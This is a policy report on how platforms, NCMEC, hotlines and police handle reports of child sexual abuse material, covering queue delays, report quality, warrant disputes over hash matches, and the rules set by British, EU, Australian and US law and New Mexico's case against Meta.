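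The companies' best argument is that many reports are mistaken. People report things they dislike, choose the wrong option, or coordinate reports to silence somebody. In 2017 Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, wrote that many flags from YouTube's ordinary users were inaccurate, whereas experts in its Trusted Flagger programme were right more than 90% of the time. If only 10 in every 100 reports are valid, a team that clears 100 an hour spends 54 minutes of each hour on mistaken ones. Making the form easier to find would bring in more valid reports, but probably more mistaken ones too. eSafety accepts that a large number of reports may reflect an accessible form rather than a large amount of abuse.

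But the companies' own forms produce some of the mistakes. A person who can't find a category for child sexual exploitation will choose a wrong one. When the gala viewer reports a lawful video because she has no other way to complain about the app's recommendations, the platform finds that the video broke no rule and counts her report as mistaken, even though she was right about the recommendations. As this happens more often, users appear less reliable, and companies can more easily justify reviewing their reports last.

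According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, survivors who reported their own images generally described very long delays, moderators who questioned whether they were telling the truth, and often no reply. One said she spent hours every day searching for and reporting images of herself, and that five new accounts appeared for each one a platform removed. These testimonies come from people the charity supports, so they can't be used to estimate how often reports fail, but they describe the burden of having to make thousands of reports, which a median doesn't measure.

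### Nine days on Twitter

In the lawsuit *Doe v. Twitter*, two boys say that when they were 13, someone posing as a 16-year-old girl tricked and then blackmailed them into sending sexual images of themselves. A video compilation later appeared on Twitter, and classmates saw it in January 2020. According to the lawsuit, one of the boys reported it and sent a picture of his ID when Twitter asked for proof of identity. His mother reported it as well. A week after the first report, when the video had more than 167,000 views, Twitter replied that it had found no violation of its policies and would take no action.

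Twitter removed it two days later, once an agent of the US Department of Homeland Security had intervened. That was nine days after the first report. If the account is accurate, the queue caused most of the delay, but the wrong decision did more harm. The family had already told Twitter the boy's age, which was the decisive fact. Without a contact in law enforcement, they might have waited much longer.

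In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit allowed two claims in the case to continue. The first is that Twitter negligently failed to promptly report the images to NCMEC once it knew about them. The second is that its reporting system was a defective product because its design made CSAM too hard to report. The court dismissed the other claims under Section 230, including those about features that allegedly helped such images spread. It did not decide whether the boys' account is true, but its ruling means that a company may have to defend the design of its reporting form before a jury, which gives it a financial reason to improve the form.

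### What shortens the wait

Extra staff help most when a team is close to its limit. If 99 reports arrive an hour, raising the team's capacity from 100 to 109 an hour cuts the average time to a decision from an hour to 6 minutes. Merging duplicate reports of the same video has a similar effect and costs less. Neither helps borderline reports much if more serious ones always go first, so a platform also needs to raise a report's priority the longer it waits, or reserve some reviewers for the bottom of the queue. Outsiders could see whether this worked if the platform published, for each category, the time within which it decides 90% of reports.

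Better reporting forms would save time before a complaint reaches the review queue. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends that platforms put a specific CSAM category in an easily found menu, offer the same reporting tools on every part of a service, and accept reports without requiring an account or personal details. Anonymous reports are harder to follow up and easier to abuse, but a reviewer who can judge an image on sight gains little from knowing who reported it.

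None of these proposals covers complaints about what the app recommends. The form needs another option for such complaints, such as "the app keeps showing me this", which would send the last 20 or so recommended items to the people who maintain the ranking model. They could group the complaints each week and start with the largest group, without having to answer each one.

Platforms can also extend the hold on suspicious videos to videos that users report, which would reduce the harm done while complaints wait for review. Organised groups could misuse this to hide videos by people they dislike, so the platform should give more weight to reports from accounts whose earlier reports were right.

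Trusted flaggers are expert bodies, such as hotlines, whose reports platforms prioritise. EU law now requires platforms to do this for bodies that national regulators have approved. Some companies also run voluntary schemes. Discord, for example, gives its partners, including eSafety and the Australian charity Kids Helpline, a separate reporting channel.

Giving priority to a small group delays everyone else very little. If trusted flaggers send 5 of the 99 reports an hour and reviewers take those first, the flaggers get a decision in a little over a minute on average, and other people wait about three minutes longer than before. The benefit disappears if a platform gives trusted flagger status to too many organisations or if the flaggers' accuracy drops.

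Trusted flaggers also have limits. Hotlines can do less about borderline images, and a priority channel for individual posts is faster than the ordinary form but still doesn't cover recommendations. Meta was also slow to act on some of the overlapping Facebook groups that Stanford's researchers had identified. Expert reports about recommendations therefore need both priority and a named engineer to receive them.

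## What happens to a report after it leaves the platform?

When a company in the United States learns of apparent CSAM on its service, federal law requires it to report the material to NCMEC, which passes the report to the police. The law does not require the company to search for it, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026). Since 2024, the REPORT Act has also required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Companies do not have to report lawful borderline images, so this process does little for most complaints about them.

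NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report, known as a CyberTip, available to the police there. In 2025, according to NCMEC, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. Reports about users in the United States mostly go to regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which may hand them to a local detective.

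### What the annual totals count

Excluding false positives that Amazon has since retracted, the CyberTipline received about 20.3 million reports in 2025, 1% fewer than in 2024. The unadjusted total rose 4%, from 20.5 million to 21.3 million, according to the Guardian article *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. The 2025 total includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services. Amazon's staff reviewed these, confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

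Meta and NCMEC changed what counts as one report. Under "batching", Meta puts many copies of a viral image or meme into a single CyberTip. If 10,000 people share the same clip, Meta may now file one report instead of 10,000. Meta says batching contributed significantly to a drop in total reports in 2024.

Changes in the law affect the totals too. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes part of both increases to the new reporting duty. In Europe, a temporary exemption that let platforms voluntarily scan for CSAM expired on 3 April 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. During an earlier gap that began in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%. So if European figures for 2026 are lower, reduced scanning is a likelier cause than a sudden fall in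 abuse.

### Why more reports can mean slower action

NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about 1 report in 400, and police also have to find the serious cases that nobody has marked as urgent. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which summarises a study from April 2024, gives the example of two reports, each of one person uploading one illegal image. An officer cannot tell from the reports which to investigate first, but one leads nowhere while the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is still abusing.

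Suppose a task force has 400 working hours a month. It spends half an hour opening, checking and closing each report, and 10 hours on each full investigation. With 200 reports, the checks take 100 hours, which leaves time for 30 investigations. If 400 useless reports also arrive, the checks take 300 hours and the task force can investigate only 10 cases.

Many reports lack basic details. More than 10% of those that companies sent in 2025 did not contain enough information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place. The law makes companies report but does not dictate what they must include, as The Washington Times (2026) pointed out. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's criticisms of eight companies. These are some of the faults listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online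 Child Exploitation* (2026), with the changes that the committee reported later:

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Fault | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | Staff check images found on the public web before reporting them |
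| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police found over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on unusable | More chat history and context |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% at first had too little user information | Resubmitted with user details and locations |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% gave any location, down from 35% in 2024 | Resubmitted about 7,000 and promised 54,000 more |

Snapchat's figure may exaggerate the problem, because officers may be more likely to send feedback on a bad report than on a good one. The Washington Times also reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports had too little information to open an investigation. It gave those figures while discussing enticement and trafficking, so they may not apply to reports of images.

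Duplicate reports also waste time. If a company splits one conversation into five reports, five officers may each read a fragment that doesn't look serious. The Stanford study found that NCMEC was getting better at linking reports about the same offender, but slowly.

### Files that nobody has opened

Police often face another delay when a company's software reports a file that no employee has viewed, because they may need a warrant to open it. Under the Fourth Amendment, American police generally need a warrant to search someone's private property, but private companies do not. If an employee has already opened the file, police may usually look at it without a warrant because they will learn nothing new. This rule, called the private-search doctrine, comes from a 1984 Supreme Court case in which FedEx staff opened a damaged parcel before federal agents examined it.

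In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers New Mexico held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. NCMEC's staff therefore can't simply open unviewed files on behalf of the police. The ruling also makes NCMEC reluctant to advise companies in writing on what to look for, because courts might then treat the companies as government agents too, and their voluntary scans as warrantless searches.

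*Ackerman* did not settle whether a hash match can replace an employee's review. Those who think it can argue that someone at the company has already viewed an identical file, so police can be virtually certain what this one contains. Those who disagree compare the file to a sealed envelope and argue that examining someone else's copy does not remove this user's right to privacy, even if the contents are the same. Three appeals courts now accept the first argument and three the second, according to *CA11* (2026), a legal blog's post on the latest ruling, from July.

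All six courts considered exact matches. Later in July, the D.C. Circuit had a case involving Google's video-matching tool, which also flags modified copies and partial matches. The court knew of no other court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match, and it left the question open. Because perceptual hashing can match edited copies, it is harder to argue that police already know what is in the file. The Supreme Court could settle at least part of this. A petition on the warrant question, *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), was listed for the justices' conference of 28 September.

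Police in New Mexico get a warrant before opening files that nobody at the platform has viewed. In *State of New Mexico v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a judge of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court cited testimony from Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's task force. Talley said that about 75% of Meta's CyberTips for New Mexico require a warrant because nobody at Meta has reviewed them, a higher rate than for any other platform. He also said that most of Meta's reports are "junk tips" on which police cannot act. Talley works for the department that sued Meta, and "junk" is a judgement rather than a counted category. The warrant figure is easier to check because a report either needs a warrant or doesn't.

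Suppose 150 of the task force's 200 reports in the earlier example each need a warrant that takes an hour to prepare. The number of full investigations would then fall from 30 to 15, even if every report were useful.

Companies could avoid this by having an employee view each file and recording that in the box provided on NCMEC's form. The Stanford researchers found that platforms often left out this information, so some police may be getting warrants for files that an employee has already seen. Companies don't view every file mainly because they have a limited number of reviewers and want to spare staff from seeing abuse repeatedly.

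The first reason is weak in Meta's case. Meta sent about 2 million reports of shared CSAM in the last quarter of 2025. Viewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 16,700 hours, which is a quarter's work for around 70 people if each is limited to four hours a day. Meta had more than 31,000 contracted moderators in 2024. Videos and reports with several files would take longer, but ten times as much work would still occupy only about 2% of those moderators. Meta could also review only the reports bound for American police. The second reason is more serious, because somebody has to look at these images, and automating the reports shifts that burden from the company's staff to the police.

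### What has changed since 2024, and Meta's reply

The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people in companies, law enforcement and civil society. Many called the CyberTipline enormously valuable, and the researchers proposed repairing it rather than replacing it. They also found that because companies had to keep reported material for only 90 days, they had often deleted it by the time police asked for it.

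Congress fixed this within weeks with the REPORT Act, which extended the preservation period to a year and lets companies keep material longer to combat child exploitation. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), by Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the study, records this change and notes that an industry group published a free guide to reporting for companies that cannot afford its membership fee. But the Act's new reporting duties have added many reports to a system whose main weakness was sorting them. Courts also remain divided over warrants, an issue the researchers had wanted the Supreme Court to resolve.

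Meta (2026) answered NCMEC's criticisms in a letter to Grassley in May. It argued that it sends more reports than its peers because it invests more in detection, and listed a series of repairs:

- It began adding network port numbers in January 2025, which help police identify a device behind a shared internet connection, and last-known coordinates on Instagram reports that April.
- Police had complained that its reports did not explain why it believed that a user who claimed to be an adult was a minor, which made it hard to persuade a judge to authorise a request for records. It now includes profile descriptions and at least 30 messages in reports based on text.
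- A surge of duplicates in mid-2025 came from expanded scanning on Instagram, and Meta says it has fixed the cause.

Meta also said that NCMEC caused some of the overload. The two had agreed on a lower-priority category for reports of sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, and NCMEC was not supposed to send these reports straight to the task forces. In January 2026 Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Meta said that fixing the error cut non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%.

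That is a substantial reduction, and Meta shouldn't be blamed for NCMEC's error. But the reduction concerns conversations, while the warrant problem mainly affects files. Coordinates and port numbers help police find a suspect, but they don't let an officer open an image without a warrant if nobody at Meta has viewed it. In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. Grassley credits his inquiry, although Meta made several of its repairs before the inquiry began in April.

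### Hotlines and removal times

Hotlines work mainly to get images removed, even if the police never find the person who posted them. At the IWF, analysts assess reports from the public and search for images themselves. When they confirm that an image is illegal, they trace the company that hosts it and ask it to remove the image, often through the hotline in the host's country. INHOPE connects 50 such hotlines. NCMEC also sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and platforms took 2.6 days on average to remove the images or videos.

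The Canadian Centre for Child Protection automates much of the search for CSAM through Project Arachnid, which crawls websites and sends notices to the companies that host the material. It has sent nearly 50 million notices since 2017, according to the centre's *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material*. CTV News reported that a 2021 analysis by the centre covered 5.4 million verified images linked to more than 760 providers. The median removal time was under 24 hours, but 10% of the images stayed online for more than 42 days.

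NCMEC's average of 2.6 days is not comparable with Arachnid's shorter median, because slow removals raise an average more than a median. If 10% of Arachnid's images took at least 42 days to remove, its average would be at least 4.2 days even if hosts had removed all the others instantly. NCMEC's average may also leave out images that platforms never removed. Arachnid's figures mostly describe websites five years ago, so they are a poor guide to how fast a social network acts today.

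The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid* found that images of older teenagers took significantly longer to remove. One likely reason is that a host can more easily claim to doubt whether a 17-year-old is a minor. Many images reappeared after removal, and another 32.8 million suspect files were waiting to be assessed. A crawler can therefore create the same backlog as automated reports when people still have to judge what it finds.

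Young people can report images of themselves through Report Remove or Take It Down, without waiting for someone else to do it. IWF analysts assess the images submitted to Report Remove. Take It Down computes a hash on the young person's own device and sends only the hash to NCMEC, so nobody there sees the image. It also accepts partly nude images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but each participating platform decides what to do about a match.

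### What to do on coming across such an image

Anyone who comes across a sexualised image of a minor should not save, copy, screenshot or forward it, even as evidence or to warn other people. Doing so can be a crime, and it creates another copy for the child to worry about. They also should not search for more images or contact the account. They should write down the account name, the time and where the image appeared, and give the address of the post only to the platform, a hotline or the police.

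It helps to report the material to the platform under the most specific category that mentions children, and to say in any comment field if the app's recommendations led to it. It also helps to report it to a national hotline, since the platform may be slow or may reject the report. The main hotlines are NCMEC's CyberTipline in the United States, the IWF in Britain, Cybertip.ca in Canada and the eSafety Commissioner in Australia. INHOPE lists hotlines in other countries.

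If a child may be in danger now, the first call should be to the emergency services. If the image arrived in a private message, it is best to ask the hotline or the police what to do before blocking the sender, because blocking deletes the conversation in some apps.

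## What does the law require of platforms?

Laws on sexualised images of minors mostly require platforms to remove the illegal ones, and some also require a fair complaints process. Rules on what a recommender may show are newer and much weaker. Almost none of them would stop a platform from recommending a lawful home video of a child to an adult who watches little besides such videos.

| Regime | Removal | Complaints | Recommender |
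|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Swift removal of illegal content once the platform knows of it | Platforms must run a process, with no fixed deadline | Limits on suggesting children's accounts; limits on children's feeds due in 2027 |
| European Union | Prompt removal once the platform knows | Appeals, outside review, priority for trusted flaggers | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks |
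| Australia | Usually 24 hours after a formal notice | People can also complain to the regulator | Expectations, with no fine for missing them |
| US federal law | 48 hours for intimate images published without consent | A request process for those images only | No specific duty; courts disagree about liability |
| New Mexico's order against Meta | Ban after one strike for child sexual exploitation | Human review within 48 hours | No minors' accounts suggested to unconnected adults |

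### Britain

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a platform must take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering CSAM, and its risk assessment must consider its algorithms. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, writes codes that turn these duties into specific measures. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying, although it may choose other measures that work equally well. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

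Ofcom's codes have covered account suggestions since March 2025. Services with a significant risk of grooming should leave children's accounts out of the suggestions other users see, and should not suggest new connections to children. These measures almost directly address the problem Meta found in its 2019 analysis of suspected groomers.

The codes also cover search. The largest search engines should let people report a search suggestion, and should withdraw it if it clearly leads to illegal content. So a person in Britain can complain about the suggested query, whereas the viewer of the swimming gala could complain about only one video at a time.

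Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on 16 November. Martin reports that they would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Large platforms would have to use tools to detect previously unseen CSAM, but only in publicly shared content. Many services already have to match uploads against hashes of known CSAM. In June 2025, Ofcom also proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent.

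The package's rule on recommendations keeps suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's feeds. Martin's list of what the rule covers does not include CSAM.

This omission is less important because platforms already have a general duty to prevent people from encountering CSAM and must remove it once they know about it. It could still matter while a flagged video waits for review. If a classifier flags the video as possible terrorism content, the new rule requires the platform to keep it out of children's feeds, but if the classifier flags it as possible CSAM, only the general duty applies. The rule does not cover adults' feeds, so it would not change what the feed shows an adult who seeks sexualised images of minors.

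In May 2026 Ofcom criticised TikTok and YouTube over their feeds. But to force a change, it has to show that a company has breached a duty, which is difficult when every video in the feed is lawful.

The British government also proposes to ban under-16s from social media. Ofcom gave the proposal as its reason for shelving limits on how other users can comment on, send gifts to or record children's livestreams. A ban would remove many of the accounts that a platform might suggest to a groomer, but not the home videos that parents post from their own accounts.

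### The European Union

The Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules on complaints. Anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. They normally have to give a name and email address, but not when reporting CSAM. This exception removes one of the deterrents the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in reporting forms. The platform has to acknowledge the notice, make a "timely" and careful decision, and tell the person the outcome. The Act does not define "timely" in hours.

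If a platform rejects a person's notice, that person has at least six months to appeal for free, and the platform can't leave the appeal entirely to software. After that, the person can go to an independent dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers.

All of this depends on somebody being able to identify an illegal item. A notice has to explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. The gala viewer could supply 20 addresses, but she would also have to argue that each video was illegal, and those arguments would all fail.

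Other parts of the Act do cover recommender systems. Every platform has to explain the main criteria behind its recommendations. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU also have to assess "systemic" risks each year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children's rights. They have to consider how their recommenders contribute to those risks and reduce the risks, if necessary by changing the algorithms. An independent auditor checks their compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

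The Act is the only one of these regimes that clearly covers a feed full of strangers' home videos, because it applies to harm to children's rights, which lawful content can cause. But it sets no figure for acceptable risk, so if a platform reported that it had assessed the danger and improved its filters, outsiders would struggle to show that it had done too little. The Act gives approved researchers a right to request internal data about such risks. The most useful figure they could request is the rate of violating recommendations among accounts that already show an interest in these images.

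The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. This helps people who want to avoid personalised recommendations, but an adult who wants sexualised images of minors will leave profiling on.

European privacy rules generally prevent services from scanning private messages. A temporary exemption allowed voluntary scanning, but it lapsed in April 2026, when the EU had not yet adopted the permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022. Without an exemption, a company that scans messages risks breaking privacy law, but it can still scan public posts, which supply most of what a feed recommends.

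### Australia

The eSafety Commissioner can order a platform to remove CSAM, usually within 24 hours, and can seek large penalties if it refuses. She can also order a search engine to delete a link in some cases where an earlier removal notice has failed. These powers over individual images are strong, but somebody has to find each image first, so they work better against a known abuse video than against a recommender that keeps surfacing new home videos.

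Under Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, platforms have been expected since 2024 to consider safety when they design and run recommenders. A company cannot be fined for ignoring this expectation, but it can be fined for refusing to answer questions from the regulator, eSafety, as X Corp. was. eSafety's May 2026 position paper on recommenders is also advice rather than law. The regulator therefore relies mainly on making companies disclose information, which is how it obtained the response times that most platforms had never published.

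### US federal law

American companies must report CSAM they discover, but no federal statute specifies how they must rank or recommend lawful posts. People who want to hold a company responsible for its recommender usually have to sue, and the company's first defence is Section 230.

That law, from 1996, says that courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect companies from federal criminal prosecution. In civil cases, judges disagree about whether a recommendation is part of publishing a user's post or is something the platform does itself:

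| Case | What the claim concerned | Did it survive Section 230? |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Suggesting content and contacts linked to Hamas | No |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) | A filter that displayed how fast users were travelling | Yes |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) | Recommending a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, who died | Yes, in part |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) | Ranking racist posts that allegedly radicalised a mass murderer | No |
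| *TikTok v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2025) | Features allegedly designed to keep children on the app | Yes |

*Lemmon* is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because the filter would have been dangerous whatever anyone posted, but *Force* and *Anderson* conflict. Most of the judges in *Force* thought that arranging other people's content is an ordinary part of publishing it, whereas the court in *Anderson* treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. The recommendations therefore fell outside a law that protects platforms only from liability for other people's content.

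The dissenting judge in *Force* argued that when Facebook suggests that two people become friends, it adds a message of its own. On that view, a platform that introduces a groomer to a thirteen-year-old has a weaker defence than one that ranks a video. Few courts have adopted this view. In *Doe v. Twitter*, the judges dismissed the claims about features that allegedly helped abuse images spread.

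The Supreme Court declined to decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it described recommendation algorithms as treating all content largely alike, and held that running them did not amount to helping a terrorist attack. So a plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to show that the company did something legally wrong. Internal evidence that the company knew whom its system was recommending would help.

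Since May 2026, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The law covers both minors and adults, and it applies to realistic AI images as well as photographs. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The act is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service.

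In the *Doe* case, the video stayed up for nine days after the boy first reported it. If the same thing happened now and he sent a valid request, Twitter would have two days to remove the video. Only the person shown or somebody acting for them can make a request, so a stranger who comes across an image cannot use the law. It also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a parent whose beach photograph has ended up in a sexualised collection could not rely on it. The law places no requirements on recommendation systems.

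### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and recorded the material and approaches the accounts received. Meta objected to these decoys, as it did to journalists' test accounts. The dispute had little effect on the remedy, because the judge's ruling relies on Meta's own documents and trial testimony.

New Mexico built its case against Meta to avoid Section 230. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, the complaint accused the company of designing its products badly and misleading the public about them, rather than suing it as a publisher. Among other things, it alleged that recommendation systems had directed children's accounts towards explicit material, predatory adults and networks that traded in exploitation.

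A jury heard the consumer-protection claims first. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they didn't know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. In March 2026, the jurors counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. By comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024. The verdict concerned what Meta told people, so it did not establish that recommending a minor's account to an adult is unlawful in itself.

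In the second part of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers things like polluted rivers. Meta's lawyers argued by analogy that a court can make a factory stop polluting the air and repair the damage, but shouldn't demolish the factory or interfere with what it makes. Biedscheid accepted the analogy but ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

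The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the claim concerned Meta's design rather than its users' posts, citing *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and the Nevada TikTok case. In August he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for awareness and prevention, and $24 million for referrals and administration. He awarded less than the state wanted, partly because other companies share the blame and partly because a 15-year plan would pay for harm that had not happened yet. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares the fund to one that pays for an environmental clean-up.

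The two sums total $942 million. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total equals a little under six days' profit. The changes to its products would probably affect the company more, especially if other states required them too.

### What the judge ordered, and what he refused

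Several parts of the order deal directly with sexual exploitation. They apply to Facebook and Instagram users in New Mexico for five years:

- Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it, though adults can still search for a child by name.
- Minors' Instagram accounts must be private by default, and a parent has to approve any change. Private accounts must not appear in recommendations, or in search unless someone enters the username.
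- Adults with no connection to a minor may not message them.
- An adult who sexually exploits a child loses all related accounts after one strike.
- A person must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.
- A person must also review each CyberTip about new CSAM before Meta sends it to NCMEC.

The 48-hour limit protects people whose reports would otherwise take the longest, even though Facebook's median was already about 12 hours in late 2024. Half of all reports take longer than the median, and Meta had not guaranteed that a person would read any of them.

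The order requires Meta only to improve on its present detection rate by 5%, not to reach an absolute target such as 99%. This target is easier to meet, but it at least makes Meta measure the rate.

In paragraph 173, Biedscheid refused to order changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. He found the state's requests vague and probably in conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230. He also thought they would disrupt Meta's business too much, and compared them to putting the factory in receivership. Elsewhere in the ruling, he raised a concern about competition, since Meta's rivals use the same kind of recommendations and were not parties to the case.

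Despite that refusal, the ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults does change what the recommender may do. The ban is a yes-or-no rule about who is eligible, and anyone with access to the recommendations can check whether the platform follows it.

The ban's weak point is home videos posted by parents. These are on adults' accounts, so neither the ban nor the private setting applies to them. Meta could comply fully and still show such a video to 940 strangers because 60 other accounts had watched it.

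Biedscheid also refused to appoint a child-safety monitor, again because the state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure. The state has to rely on Meta's twice-yearly reports and go back to court if it finds a breach. Researchers may give it some help, since Meta has to keep its research library open and university oversight boards, rather than the company, will decide who qualifies to use it.

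Meta said it would appeal. By 26 August it had not done so, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*, but it had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money in the meantime. Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts* suggests Meta's appeals could test the limits of Section 230. A higher court could uphold the jury's verdict about misleading statements and still strike down the restrictions on the product, because the verdict and the restrictions rest on different laws.

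### The settlement with the other states

On 26 August, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced its own deal worth more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that most of the obligations would last ten years. An independent auditor with access to Meta's data and staff would check Meta's compliance and publish summaries. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the main agreement still needed a federal judge's approval.

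The settlement mainly concerns how long teenagers spend on the apps. It sets a two-hour daily limit by default, blocks access from midnight to 6 a.m. and hides the number of likes. Meta would also have to offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised. Fairplay, a child-advocacy group, said it was disappointed that the deal did not turn off by default the algorithms "that connect kids to predators" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

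A default of that kind would reduce the recommendations a teenager sees based on her past behaviour, but if her account is public, the system could still recommend her to adults whose own feeds remain personalised. New Mexico's order also covers the adult's side, which makes it the better model for preventing grooming, even though it applies to only one small state. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, made a similar comparison, saying he had hoped the national deal would include stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

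The settlement's auditor is an advantage that New Mexico lacks. An auditor could repeat Meta's 2019 analysis every year.

### Objections about privacy

Most privacy objections concern private messages. Child-protection campaigners wanted Ofcom to require client-side scanning, in which software on a user's phone checks images before the phone encrypts and sends them. Supporters argue that nothing else can find CSAM in end-to-end encrypted chats, which the company can't read. Security researchers reply that having a phone inspect messages for a company defeats the purpose of encryption, whatever the phone is looking for. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and dropped it the following year after criticism.

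Ofcom concluded that it has no power over devices under the Act. Another part of the law lets it order a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, even in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for that technology took effect only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them. Ofcom's guidance lets encrypted services judge a whole group by its picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom admits that this may "interfere significantly" with privacy, and an innocent member could lose access to a group because of a name someone else chose.

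Biedscheid let Meta keep encryption on WhatsApp, partly because WhatsApp does not recommend people or posts, and on Facebook, which few teenagers in New Mexico use. Meta had already ended encryption on Instagram, and he ordered the company not to bring it back there for five years.

These objections have much less force against rules for feeds. A platform has to process a public post to recommend it, so checking whether the post is suitable to recommend reveals little that the company doesn't already know. Examining the viewer is more intrusive. To notice that an adult's feed has filled with strangers' children, the platform must draw a conclusion about his sexual interests, which could ruin him if it leaked or reached the police by mistake. A law requiring such a check could limit the danger by allowing the company to use the result only to restrict recommendations and by making it delete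 the result soon afterwards.

Bans raise a similar worry, because they may punish someone by mistake. Under the new British rules, platforms would have to permanently ban any adult they find sharing CSAM or grooming children. Victims would be exempt, and people who promptly report unwanted images might be too. Without an exception for people who report, someone could get an enemy banned by sending him an illegal image. People also need a real way to appeal, as the case of the San Francisco father and Google showed.

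Age checks affect far more people. A platform can't keep minors' accounts away from adults unless it knows which users are minors. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, told Gioino that the national settlement would "subject all users to invasive age assurance". Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported that Meta had warned it would have to leave New Mexico if ordered to verify ages. Torrez replied that the company could verify ages but refused to put children's safety first.

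Biedscheid chose a compromise that Meta had proposed, though he called it "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must estimate users' ages from what they do on the platform, and treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as a minor until they prove otherwise. Instagram had about 1.03 million adult users in New Mexico in March 2024. If Meta mistook 2% of them for minors, about 20,600 adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's restrictions. This would be a real burden on them, but demanding documents from everyone would burden far more people.

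Some safeguards don't require a platform to know its viewers' ages. For example, it could stop recommending strangers' home videos of children to anyone.

### Objections about free speech

The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect CSAM made with real children, so American law can forbid platforms from distributing it. Most borderline images, however, are lawful. A law requiring companies to withhold certain lawful videos from certain viewers would regulate speech, and a court would ask whether a narrower rule could protect children equally well.

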